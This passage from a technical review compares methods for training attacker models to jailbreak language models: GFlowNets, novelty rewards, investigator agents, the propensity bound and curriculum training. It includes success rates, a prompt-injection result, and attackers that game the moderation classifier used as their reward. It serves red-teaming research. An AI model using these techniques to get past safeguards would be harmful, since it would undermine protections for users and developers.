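
The GFlowNet alone did worse than untrained GPT-2 on Gemma-2b-it and on nine of the ten other models. Lee and colleagues suspect that safety-trained models give harmful replies too rarely to guide its training. The fluency factor may also be partly responsible, since retraining the GFlowNet on prompts it had found raised the success rate to 85.16%. With the second stage, success rates on the ten other models ranged from 22.94% to 77.16%.

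The search probably contributes more when the model under test is harder to attack. The batch sizes imply that the GFlowNet generated about 320,000 new prompts during training. The fine-tuned GPT-2 it started from succeeds 0.17% of the time against Llama-2-7b-chat, so 320,000 of its prompts would contain about 540 successes. The GFlowNet run against that model collected 9,021. Against Gemma-2b-it, the starting model succeeds at least 3.94% of the time, which would give more than 12,000 successes. A tester might therefore get a similar collection for Gemma-2b-it by sampling from the starting model and filtering the results.

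Training against Llama-2-7b-chat took about 127 hours with REINFORCE, 103 hours with novelty rewards, and 42 hours with the GFlowNet. The second stage added two hours. Replay probably explains part of the GFlowNet's shorter training time, because stored prompts can be reused without generating new replies.

The second stage also makes the temperature less important. At τ = 1, a prompt with h = 0.9 gets 1.8 times the weight of an equally fluent one with h = 0.5. The factor rises to about 360 at τ = 0.1 and more than 10²⁵ at τ = 0.01. Lee and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.01 to 1 and found that the GFlowNet alone lost much of either its variety or its success. After the second stage, attackers did well on both at every temperature.

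### Why the novelty baseline scored zero

The attacker with novelty rewards started from the same fine-tuned GPT-2, so training reduced its success rate from at least 3.94% to zero. One plausible reason is that almost any odd prompt earns a novelty reward, while harmful replies are rare, so the attacker learned to produce unusual prompts and lost its ability to produce effective ones. Lower weights on the novelty terms might have prevented this. Lee and colleagues say they found it hard to balance novelty and attack success, even though the same method produced effective attacks on less protected models.

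Novelty rewards have worked better in other studies, but not reliably. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) used a larger attacker, with 1.5 billion parameters. Gemma-3-4b-it resisted 33.3% of its prompts on average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47.1 percentage points, which fits one run in which the attacker failed completely and two in which it succeeded almost every time. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024), the same kind of baseline succeeded 69% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo, with a spread of 42 points over three runs.

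If one training run in three fails, five independent runs would all fail only about 0.4% of the time. Lee and colleagues report averages over five runs, so bad luck can't easily explain their 0% result unless all five runs sampled from a single trained attacker. The more likely causes are the weights, the small attacker and the scarcity of harmful replies, so the result is poor evidence against novelty rewards in general.

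There is better evidence that novelty rewards produce less variety than they seem to. Yun and colleagues show example prompts that are nearly all about weaknesses in computer networks. Beutel and colleagues found that attacks from their novelty-reward baseline looked fairly uniform to a human reader, although the baseline scored better on diversity than plain reinforcement learning.

### How researchers score diversity

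The most common score for the variety of an attacker's prompts is the average cosine distance between their embeddings. This distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 0 for identical prompts and about 1 for prompts with unrelated embeddings. Other scores count shared words. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a reference text. Self-BLEU compares each prompt with the attacker's other prompts in this way, so a low value means more variety.

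Two attackers can have nearly the same average distance between prompts even if one finds far more kinds of attack. Suppose one attacker has only two prompts, with a distance of 1 between them, and writes each half the time. Its average distance is 0.5. Another attacker that writes a thousand different prompts, each at a distance of 0.5 from the rest, gets almost the same score. Word overlap can make paraphrases of one request look like different attacks, because they may have few words in common. Both scores also increase with meaningless variation. Beutel and colleagues found that their attacker could raise its diversity by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised long prompts.

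Yun and colleagues propose a categorical distance. Llama-Guard assigns each prompt to one of 11 categories of harm, and the score is the chance that two random prompts belong to different categories. An attacker that used six categories equally often would score about 83%. By this measure, prompts from the GFlowNet and the novelty baseline have little variety, even though their cosine distances are fairly high. The GFlowNet examples are all requests for ways to find out where someone lives. The categorical score doesn't measure variety within a category or distinguish kinds of harm for which the classifier has no category.

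Two prompts can also ask for different things in the same style. To measure variety of style, Beutel and colleagues remove the part of each prompt's embedding that lies in the directions of the attacker's goal embeddings, then compute distances between the remainders. No single score covers style, subject and the number of distinct attacks, and an attacker trained on a score for one of these will tend to do well on that score.

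### Attackers with an assigned goal

A tester can also get varied attacks by giving the attacker different goals. Beutel and colleagues have a language model write thousands of attack goals, each with a yes-or-no question that a grader can use to check whether an attack achieved the goal. The attacker receives one goal and makes a series of attempts. The reward for the first attempt is the product of scores for success, brevity, and similarity to an example attack. For later attempts, the similarity score is replaced by a score for difference in style from the earlier attempts. Because the scores are multiplied, a high score on one can't offset a very low score on another.

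They trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's moderation classifier judged whether the replies were harmful.

| Attacker | Embedding distance | Style distance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Novelty rewards | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Assigned goals, single attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
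| Assigned goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, rewarded for style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

By these scores, the new attackers combine success and variety much better than the two earlier kinds. But when Beutel and colleagues judged the attacks by their assigned goals, the success rate fell to 15% for the single-attempt attacker and 3% for the others. The success reward averaged the moderation score and the goal score, and the attackers had mostly learned to raise the moderation score rather than the goal score.

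The approach worked better for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other outside source that the model reads. No general classifier can judge those attacks, so the question specific to each goal was the only measure of success. The trained attackers succeeded 32% to 42% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained one.

Lochab, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERA*, train a separate attacker for each harmful request. Their target is the distribution of prompts given that the reply is harmful:

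σ(x) ∝ P(harmful reply | x) · f(x)

This target is again harm times fluency, but without the tenth power. Its normalising constant is the rate of harmful replies when the prompts come from f. But weak prompts can dominate the target. If one prompt in 10,000 always worked and the others worked 1% of the time, the strong prompt would make up only about 1% of the target.

Lochab and colleagues train the attacker with REINFORCE to minimise KL(q‖σ), using a judge's score in place of the unknown probability of harm. On HarmBench, a standard benchmark of 400 requests, its success rate averaged 50.5% across eight models, all now old. Its prompts shared fewer words with one another than those from two methods that start from human-written templates. But training stops as soon as one prompt works, because the attacker degenerated when training continued. It may therefore never have got close to its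 target distribution, and the variety could come largely from the model it started as. *VERA-V* (2025) applies the same approach to pairs of text and images.

### One classifier as reward and judge

The classifier that supplied the reward also judged nearly all these attacks, as in the larger RePULSe experiments, so an attacker can score well by finding the classifier's mistakes. Lee and colleagues saw this when they trained a GFlowNet attacker against Llama-2-7b-chat with a hate-speech classifier. In their examples, the model refused every request, but the classifier scored the exchanges between 0.72 and 0.96, while Llama-Guard scored them at 0.02 or less. Attackers trained with REINFORCE and with novelty rewards exploited the same weakness.

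Testing the prompts on other models would not have exposed the error, because the hate-speech classifier seems to have reacted to words in the request, which stay the same whichever model replies. Prompts that fool such a classifier would therefore appear to transfer almost perfectly.

Llama-Guard seems to take the model's answer into account, since REINFORCE's prompts scored 98.45% on one model and 0% on nine others. But it can still flag harmless answers. Yun and colleagues list one successful attack that asks about the standard treatment for tetanus, which the model answered correctly and Llama-Guard classified as specialised advice. The reported rates therefore include both serious failures and ordinary answers on sensitive subjects, in unknown proportions.

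Comparisons between methods that use the same judge are somewhat more reliable than the rates themselves, but a method that explores more widely may also find more of the judge's mistakes. The goal-specific questions used by Beutel and colleagues show how much a second measure of success can change the result.

### Training against the prompts found

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the attacks help make a model safer. They took 1,024 prompts from each attacker, had Gemma-2b-it write refusals to them, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on prompts from the second-stage attacker gave harmful replies to 3.75% of that attacker's prompts, compared with 81% to 92% for the other copies.

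That comparison favours the second-stage attacker, because its prompts were used for both training and testing. A fairer comparison uses the attacks from GPT-2 with five examples. These succeeded 1.68% of the time against the copy trained on second-stage prompts, and 15.18% against the copy trained on prompts from that same source. The likely reason is that Gemma-2b-it already refused most of the prompts that untrained GPT-2 wrote, so training on them taught it little.

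Six general benchmarks showed almost no loss of ability. None of them measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, so a model that had begun refusing more of them could also have scored well.

Yun and colleagues use this kind of training to widen the search. At regular intervals during an Active Attacks run, they fine-tune the model under test to refuse the successful prompts found so far. They then reset the attacker to its starting state and empty its replay buffer. Prompts that used to work no longer earn a reward, so the reset attacker has to find others. After five rounds, they train a final attacker on everything collected and fine-tune the original model on 1,024 of that attacker's prompts.

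RePULSe also changes the model under test during the search, but its goal is to produce the changed model. Active Attacks uses its intermediate models only to push the attacker toward different prompts. Although the search used altered models, about 89% of the final attacker's prompts succeeded against the original models, averaged over four of them, compared with about 97% for the GFlowNet with its second stage.

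The paper's headline figure is a 400-fold improvement in "cross-attack success", which is the ratio of success rates in two different tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Prompts from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a model fine-tuned on GFlowNet prompts, and GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against a model fine-tuned on Active Attacks prompts. The ratio is large mainly because the second rate is close to zero. The first rate also varied by about 26 points over three runs.

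The comparison is clearer on attacks that neither method trained on. Averaged over the four models, the versions fine-tuned on GFlowNet prompts resisted 83.6% of prompts from the novelty baseline and 93.4% of those from REINFORCE, while the versions fine-tuned on Active Attacks prompts resisted 99.3% and 100%. The extra fine-tuning added 1.3 hours to a run of 22.6 hours. Since the gain is consistent and the added time is small, changing the model during the search looks worthwhile, at least for models of the size tested (1.5 to 7 billion parameters).

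### Transfer between models

Transfer matters to a tester who lacks the resources to train an attacker against every model. Lee and colleagues improve it with little compute by rescoring the stored prompts with replies from the new model and repeating only the second stage. This raised success on all five models they tried.

In the most striking transfer result, prompts from an attacker trained against Llama-2-7b-chat succeeded 65% of the time on GPT-4o, slightly more than the 62.7% on Llama-2-7b-chat itself. The printed examples are mostly plain requests with no trick in the wording, so part of the 65% may come from GPT-4o answering borderline questions rather than from a weakness the two models share.

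Selection can also inflate transfer rates. Lochab and colleagues report that prompts found against Llama-2-7b worked on 35% to 63% of attempts against seven other models. Their attack had succeeded against Llama-2-7b on about 43 of the 400 requests, and the transfer rates appear to cover only those successes, since the reported percentages fit a sample of 43. Requests that succeed against a resistant model are probably among the easiest to get past any model. Prompts found against Gemini-Pro, which was less resistant in their tests, never worked on the two Llama-2 models.

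Prompts found against one model may transfer better to other models as training data than as attacks. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned nine other models, of 3 to 70 billion parameters, on prompts that Active Attacks found against the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. These models resisted between 97% and 99% of a mixed set of attacks, though the set included prompts from Active Attacks. Models fine-tuned on GFlowNet prompts instead resisted between 56% and nearly 100%.

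The newest test of the GFlowNet approach is *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, August 2026), which trained a Qwen3 attacker with 1.7 billion parameters against Gemma3-4b, with attacks in English and Turkish. A prompt counted as a success if the average harm score of five sampled replies exceeded 0.5. Fine-tuning on example attacks alone gave a success rate of 8%, and adding the GFlowNet and the second stage raised it to 79%. The average cosine similarity between prompts fell from 0.62 to 0.54, so by that measure the prompts also became more varied.

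This confirms that the two stages together still work on more recent small models. It doesn't show which stage is responsible, or whether ordinary reinforcement learning would have done as well, because Ozcam and colleagues did not test either. They also give no error bars. Training with LlamaGuard instead of Qwen3Guard increased success and reduced variety in Turkish, but had the opposite effect in English.

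The English attacks worked nearly as well on the larger Gemma3-12b, but the Turkish ones were much less successful there. Ozcam and colleagues attribute the drop to the Turkish prompts being more similar to each other. That fits what happened to REINFORCE's near-identical prompts, but the larger model may also refuse more reliably in Turkish.

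## Comparison with searching for individual adversarial prompts

A trained attacker writes prompts in bulk, but a tester can also search for them one at a time. The tester picks a harmful request, varies the wording until the model under test complies, and starts again with the next request.

GCG, which Zhao and colleagues used to attack their trained models, searches for an adversarial suffix, using the model's gradients to choose changes that are likely to make a compliant opening more probable. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) note in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* that the resulting suffixes are often gibberish, which makes them easy to detect.

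Evolutionary search alters the prompts in a collection to try to improve it. Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to alter the prompts. Its collection has separate places for different subjects and styles of attack, and the aim is to fill each place with the most effective prompt of its kind.

Other searches use a language-model agent, which writes a prompt, reads the reply and revises the prompt over several turns to raise a judge's score. Chao and colleagues (2023) state in their paper's title that their version takes twenty queries.

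The table compares these searches with the two kinds of learned sampler. The entries are tendencies, and particular versions of each method can differ.

| | Suffix optimisation | Evolutionary archive | Revising agent | Trained attacker | Proposal over outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Suffix of a request | Whole prompts | Whole prompts | Whole prompts | Outputs for given prompts |
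| Access needed | Weights | Text alone | Text alone | Text alone, or token probabilities | Token probabilities |
| Cost of first find | One search | One search | One search, often short | A training run | A training run |
| Cost of each later find | Another search per request | More alterations | Another search per request | A few prompts and replies | A few outputs |
| Fluency | Low | High | High | High with a fluency term | Close to the model's own |
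| Diversity | Low | High across the archive's categories | Limited | Depends on the objective | Depends on the fit |
| Supports a failure rate | No | No | No | Only with weights and a known population of prompts | Yes, for the given prompts |

Lee and colleagues name two drawbacks of optimising each prompt separately. Every request requires a new search, and the resulting prompts transfer poorly. Meade and colleagues (2024) found that GCG's prompts for one model did not work on others.

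Training an attacker makes sense when a tester wants many successes. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* reports training costs for attackers that try to get instructions for making chemical weapons, explosives and illegal drugs. Training an attacker for a single request cost about $50. Training one on eight requests together cost about $200, and it could then be used on 39 others without further training, which works out to about $4 for each of the 47 requests, before the cost of sampling. A tester who needed only one success per request would still spend less on a search that reliably succeeded for under $4 per request.

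### Existence and frequency

Let u(x) be the share of user prompts that are exactly x, and e(x) the elicitation probability, the chance that the model fails when it answers x. The failure rate in deployment is then

Σ_x u(x) · e(x)

A prompt search looks for a prompt x with a large e(x) and ignores u(x). If it finds a prompt on which the model fails 80% of the time, the failure rate in deployment is at least 0.8 · u(x), which may be practically zero because nobody types a ten-token string of gibberish by chance. Once someone publishes the string, u(x) depends on how many people copy it, which the model's properties don't determine. A successful search is therefore good evidence of what a determined attacker could do, but we can infer little from it about what ordinary users will encounter.

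Fluent prompts are more worrying, but real users may never send them. In her talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann, who works at the non-profit AI research lab Transluce, says the lab's own attackers learn which situations bring out a behaviour, but not how likely those situations are in the real world. She suggests measuring behaviour on real user data where it is available, and Transluce is also building simulated users. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues likewise depend on sampling queries from a population, so prompts found by a search can't replace that sample.

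A failed search for adversarial prompts is weak evidence that a model is safe. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, attackers trained directly against OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had no success in 768 attempts on each of three requests. Attackers produced by the paper's method succeeded in 26% to 61% of attempts on the same requests.

A sampler of outputs for fixed prompts can miss failures that depend on how a request is worded. Suppose that a model answers a plainly worded request harmfully once in 10¹² draws, but does so half the time when the request is framed unusually. A perfect proposal for the plain wording would produce many harmful replies, and its weights would correctly give a failure rate of 10⁻¹². The tester would conclude that the request is safe, and nothing in the replies would reveal the unusual framing.

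RePULSe has this limitation because it draws its prompts from a fixed dataset. Training on ordinary wording may also protect the model against unusual wording, but Zhao and colleagues tested adversarial suffixes on only ten prompts.

### Investigator agents

Li and colleagues try to keep the precision of a search for a particular behaviour without paying for a new search each time. They train an investigator, an attacker model that reads a description of the wanted behaviour and writes a prompt to produce it. In the simplest case, the description is an exact output y. The investigator q then maximises

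average over x from q(· | y) of [log p(y | x) − c₁ · log q(x | y) + c₂ · log p(x)]

The first term favours prompts that make y likely. The second favours variety, because it rewards an investigator for spreading its probability over many prompts. The third favours prompts that the model under test would find fluent. For positive c₁, the best investigator writes prompts in proportion to

p(y | x)^(1/c₁) · p(x)^(c₂/c₁)

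If both constants are 1, this is the Bayesian posterior p(x | y), the distribution of text that would have come before y if the model had written both. The investigator is therefore another sampler with a target distribution over prompts. The probability of one chosen output replaces the harm score that Lee and colleagues used.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues set c₁ to 0.6 and c₂ to 0.1, which makes fluency count for much less. With these constants, the weights of the two readable prompts would differ by a factor of about 14,000, compared with 10²⁴ under Lee and colleagues' target.

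Li and colleagues train the investigator in three stages. First, they have the model continue many existing texts and train the investigator on the reversed pairs, so that it learns to predict a beginning from its continuation. These data are easy to collect, and they teach the investigator to write about the right subject. Next, they use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the investigator on pairs of its own prompts to favour the one that makes y more probable. Finally, they train further investigators with a penalty on prompts that the earlier ones would have written, and combine them all. This stage is a form of Frank–Wolfe optimisation, a standard method that approaches an optimum by averaging a series of simpler solutions.

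On ordinary web text, DPO raised the average elicitation score, which is based on log p(y | x), from −1.23 to −0.92. It also cut the entropy of the prompts, a measure of their variety, from 0.90 to 0.40, mostly because the investigator learned to put the wanted text in the prompt and rely on the model to repeat it. Combining four rounds raised the entropy to 1.43. The average score fell to −1.15, but the best of several prompts scored −0.53, compared with −0.62 for DPO alone, so the combination works better for a tester who can try several prompts.

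On AdvBench, a set of harmful strings and requests, the investigators got Llama-3.1-8B to produce 98.8% of 574 harmful strings exactly and to comply with all 50 harmful requests. For each target, however, the investigator wrote 25 prompts, and Li and colleagues kept the one with the highest elicitation probability. If 17% of prompts worked and the attempts were independent, at least one of 25 would work 99% of the time. The result on strings is also weaker evidence of harmful behavior than it seems, because the example prompts mostly instruct the model to repeat the string, and repeating a threat on request isn't the same as threatening someone.

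The prompts for the 50 requests also worked on other models, succeeding on 98% of the requests with Llama-3.3-70B and 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The starting data came from real chatbot conversations, which may include attacks written by people. When Li and colleagues used synthetic conversations instead, success stayed at 100% on the original model but fell to 88% on Llama-3.3-70B and to zero on Claude. The investigator's success on the model it trained against therefore doesn't depend on copying human attacks, though its success on Claude may.

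### Choosing an output before a prompt

A tester usually wants to elicit a kind of behaviour rather than an exact string. Li and colleagues first tried training the investigator directly on a judge's verdict, but the average score was −1.13, the same as with the reversed pairs alone. They then used two models, one that writes a response fitting the description and another that writes a prompt that makes this response likely. This raised the average score to −0.70, slightly better than the −0.77 for the original prompts they had used to build the test.

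The likely reason is that the two-part method gives a more detailed signal. If the model never shows the behaviour, the judge gives nearly every prompt the same low score. But p(y | x) differs from prompt to prompt even when y is far too rare to appear in a sample.

Li and colleagues used the method to try to make Llama-3.1-8B state common misconceptions, and it succeeded for 85.2% of them with 25 prompts per misconception. Training on the reversed pairs alone reached 81.7%, so the later training stages added little here. Pooling the prompts from three rounds raised the figure to 93%, but used 75 prompts per misconception.

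A search that fixes a single response may also target wording that the model would never produce, even though hundreds of other responses would fit the description equally well. Adding up the probabilities of all the responses that fit would be better, and importance sampling can estimate this sum.

### Deriving the propensity bound

Transluce developed the propensity bound for this purpose in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025). Let r(x, y) run from 0 for a reply that fully shows the behaviour to 100 for one that doesn't show it at all. For a prompt x, the quantity of interest is the normalising constant of the tilted target:

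Z(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) · exp(−β r(x, y))

If β is large enough, this is close to the probability that the reply fully shows the behaviour. At β = 1.1, for example, a reply that falls ten points short counts about 1/60,000 as much as one that shows it fully.

Estimating Z(x) from the model's own replies fails when the behaviour is rare, so the tester draws replies from a proposal q that shows the behaviour readily. Importance sampling gives

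Z(x) = average over y from q of [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] · exp(−β r(x, y))

The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). Therefore

log Z(x) ≥ average over y from q of [−β r(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)]

The right-hand side is the propensity bound, the lower bound on log Z used earlier to check a proposal. It is lower than log Z by KL(q‖σ). Here, the attacker that writes x receives the bound as its reward.

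Suppose a model complies with one wording of a request once in a million draws and with another once in 100,000. An attacker that learns from the model's replies will almost certainly see only refusals for both, so it has no reason to prefer either. Now suppose the proposal is a copy of the model with its refusals removed, which always complies and writes the compliant replies in the same proportions as the original. The reward for each reply, log p − log q, is then −13.8 for the first wording and −11.5 for the second, so the attacker can tell that the second is better long before either one works.

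The bounds in this example also depend heavily on the proposal. If it refused half the time, each refusal would score about −109 at β = 1.1. The bounds would fall to about −61.2 and −60.1, and the difference of 1.1 between the wordings would be hard to detect among single rewards that differ by nearly 100. A proposal that produces only some kinds of bad reply, missing 60% of the failures, would lower the bound by only 0.9. The bound is therefore fairly robust to such gaps as a guide for search, but a tester who wants the failure rate itself should average the weights, not their logarithms.

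A later version also draws a reply from the model under test. It computes a reward from each reply, takes the larger, and subtracts log 2. The average of two unbiased estimates of Z(x) is also unbiased and is at least half the larger one, so the new reward is still, on average, a lower bound on log Z(x). The proposal's replies provide the signal while successes are rare, and the model's own replies provide it once the attacker has found prompts that work.

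### How well the bound works

According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page that presents Transluce to job seekers, the lab used the bound to train attackers against Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. The attackers found previously unknown failures, including models that encouraged self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts. A gibberish suffix would never reveal these failures, and they matter for ordinary users if the prompts are as natural as they seem.

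*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* compares the bound with another method of handling rare successes. That method trains an attacker against a copy of the model with its refusals removed, then restores the refusals in steps as the attacker improves. It requires access to the model's weights but doesn't use importance weights. All three kinds of attacker in the table were trained on eight requests and tested on 39 new ones. A reply counted as a success only if it met every criterion in a strict list.

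| Training method | Gemma-4-31b-it | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reinforcement learning | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| Restoring refusals in steps | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| Propensity bound | 60.0% | 62.8% |

Against Gemma, restoring refusals in steps and the bound both worked far better than direct training, which failed almost completely in two of three runs. Against gpt-oss-120b, direct training did slightly better than restoring refusals in steps and somewhat worse than the bound. An attacker trained on several requests can learn from the easier ones, so a proposal over outputs seems to matter most when attacks rarely succeed even on those.

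The results were quite different with one attacker per request. The paper tested twelve combinations of request and model, using requests on which an untrained attacker had failed in all of about 5,100 attempts. The bound gave a success rate of 10% on one combination and zero on the rest. Restoring refusals in steps did better on all twelve, with success rates from under 1% to 61%.

One cause is that the attackers often refused to write attacks, and training with the bound didn't change this. Refusals are only part of the explanation, because only one run in three had any success when starting from an attacker that no longer refused. Using four times as many prompts per step did not help in any of three runs.

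The bound was also very sensitive to its settings. The researchers tried 17 combinations of β and reward version on one request. One combination had a success rate of 20%, one had 0.8%, and the other 15 had 0%. β = 1.1 worked, while 0.9 and 1.3 had little or no success. This range is so narrow that luck in individual runs may explain part of the difference.

These results come from a competitor that used a different proposal and smaller batches than Transluce did. The results show that the bound can fail badly when training has only one goal, but a better proposal or larger batches might have changed the outcome.

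### Adding search to a trained attacker

A tester can also search with a trained attacker, most simply by sampling many prompts from it and keeping any that work. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) analyses this approach for prompts sampled to fit a chosen response. An attacker that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 300 independent draws for a 95% chance of at least one success. An attacker with a modest success rate and varied prompts can therefore be more useful than one that repeats a single prompt.

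OpenAI combines training and search on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that learns through self-play and also searches during attacks. OpenAI used it to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to prompt injection and other attacks. The paper reports that robustness improves when developers increase the search, the self-play training and the range of training environments together, so this result doesn't show how much the search contributes. The attacker has had less training on multi-turn conversations and ordinary jailbreaks, so the claim is strongest for prompt injection.

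### Comparing methods at equal cost

Most success rates in this field can't be ranked against one another. Li and colleagues report 98.8% for harmful strings and 100% for harmful requests, and list GCG at 57% and 56%. They warn that the GCG figures come from Llama 2 and a different selection of test data. Adaptive Attacks, another prompt search in their table, also reached 100% on the requests, so a perfect score isn't evidence that training a sampler works better than searching for prompts.

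Success rates also depend on how success is defined. Zhao and colleagues counted a suffix as successful if any of 1,000 replies scored below a threshold, Li and colleagues kept the best of 25 prompts, and *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* reports the success rate of single attempts. On one request in that paper, attackers trained with the propensity bound got Gemma to meet at least one of six criteria in 96% of replies, but never all six. Judging adds further noise, since different judges agreed on 78% to 90% of the verdicts and two passes by the same judge agreed on 93%.

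Even the comparison between the bound and restoring refusals in steps uses equal training steps, not equal compute. A run on a single request had 400 steps of 64 prompts each, or 25,600 prompts. Restoring refusals in steps requires one reply per prompt, while the later version of the bound requires two and must also compute their probabilities. Direct training had an advantage over the other methods because it started from an attacker that had already learned not to refuse.

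It isn't clear that training takes less compute than even plain sampling to find a first success. The untrained attacker found nothing in 5,100 attempts, which is compatible with a success rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, 25,600 attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success. Training probably does make later successes much easier to find. On the four requests chosen for gpt-oss-120b, the attackers trained by restoring refusals succeeded on 26% to 61% of attempts, probably at least 400 times as often as the untrained attacker.

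A fair test of prompt search would use the same model, requests and judge, and would count every reply, including those drawn during training. With 25,600 replies, an agent that used twenty queries per search could run 1,280 searches on a single request. If 1% of them worked, the tester would have about 13 successful prompts. That would be enough to show that the failure exists, but far too few to train the model against it if that required thousands of varied examples.
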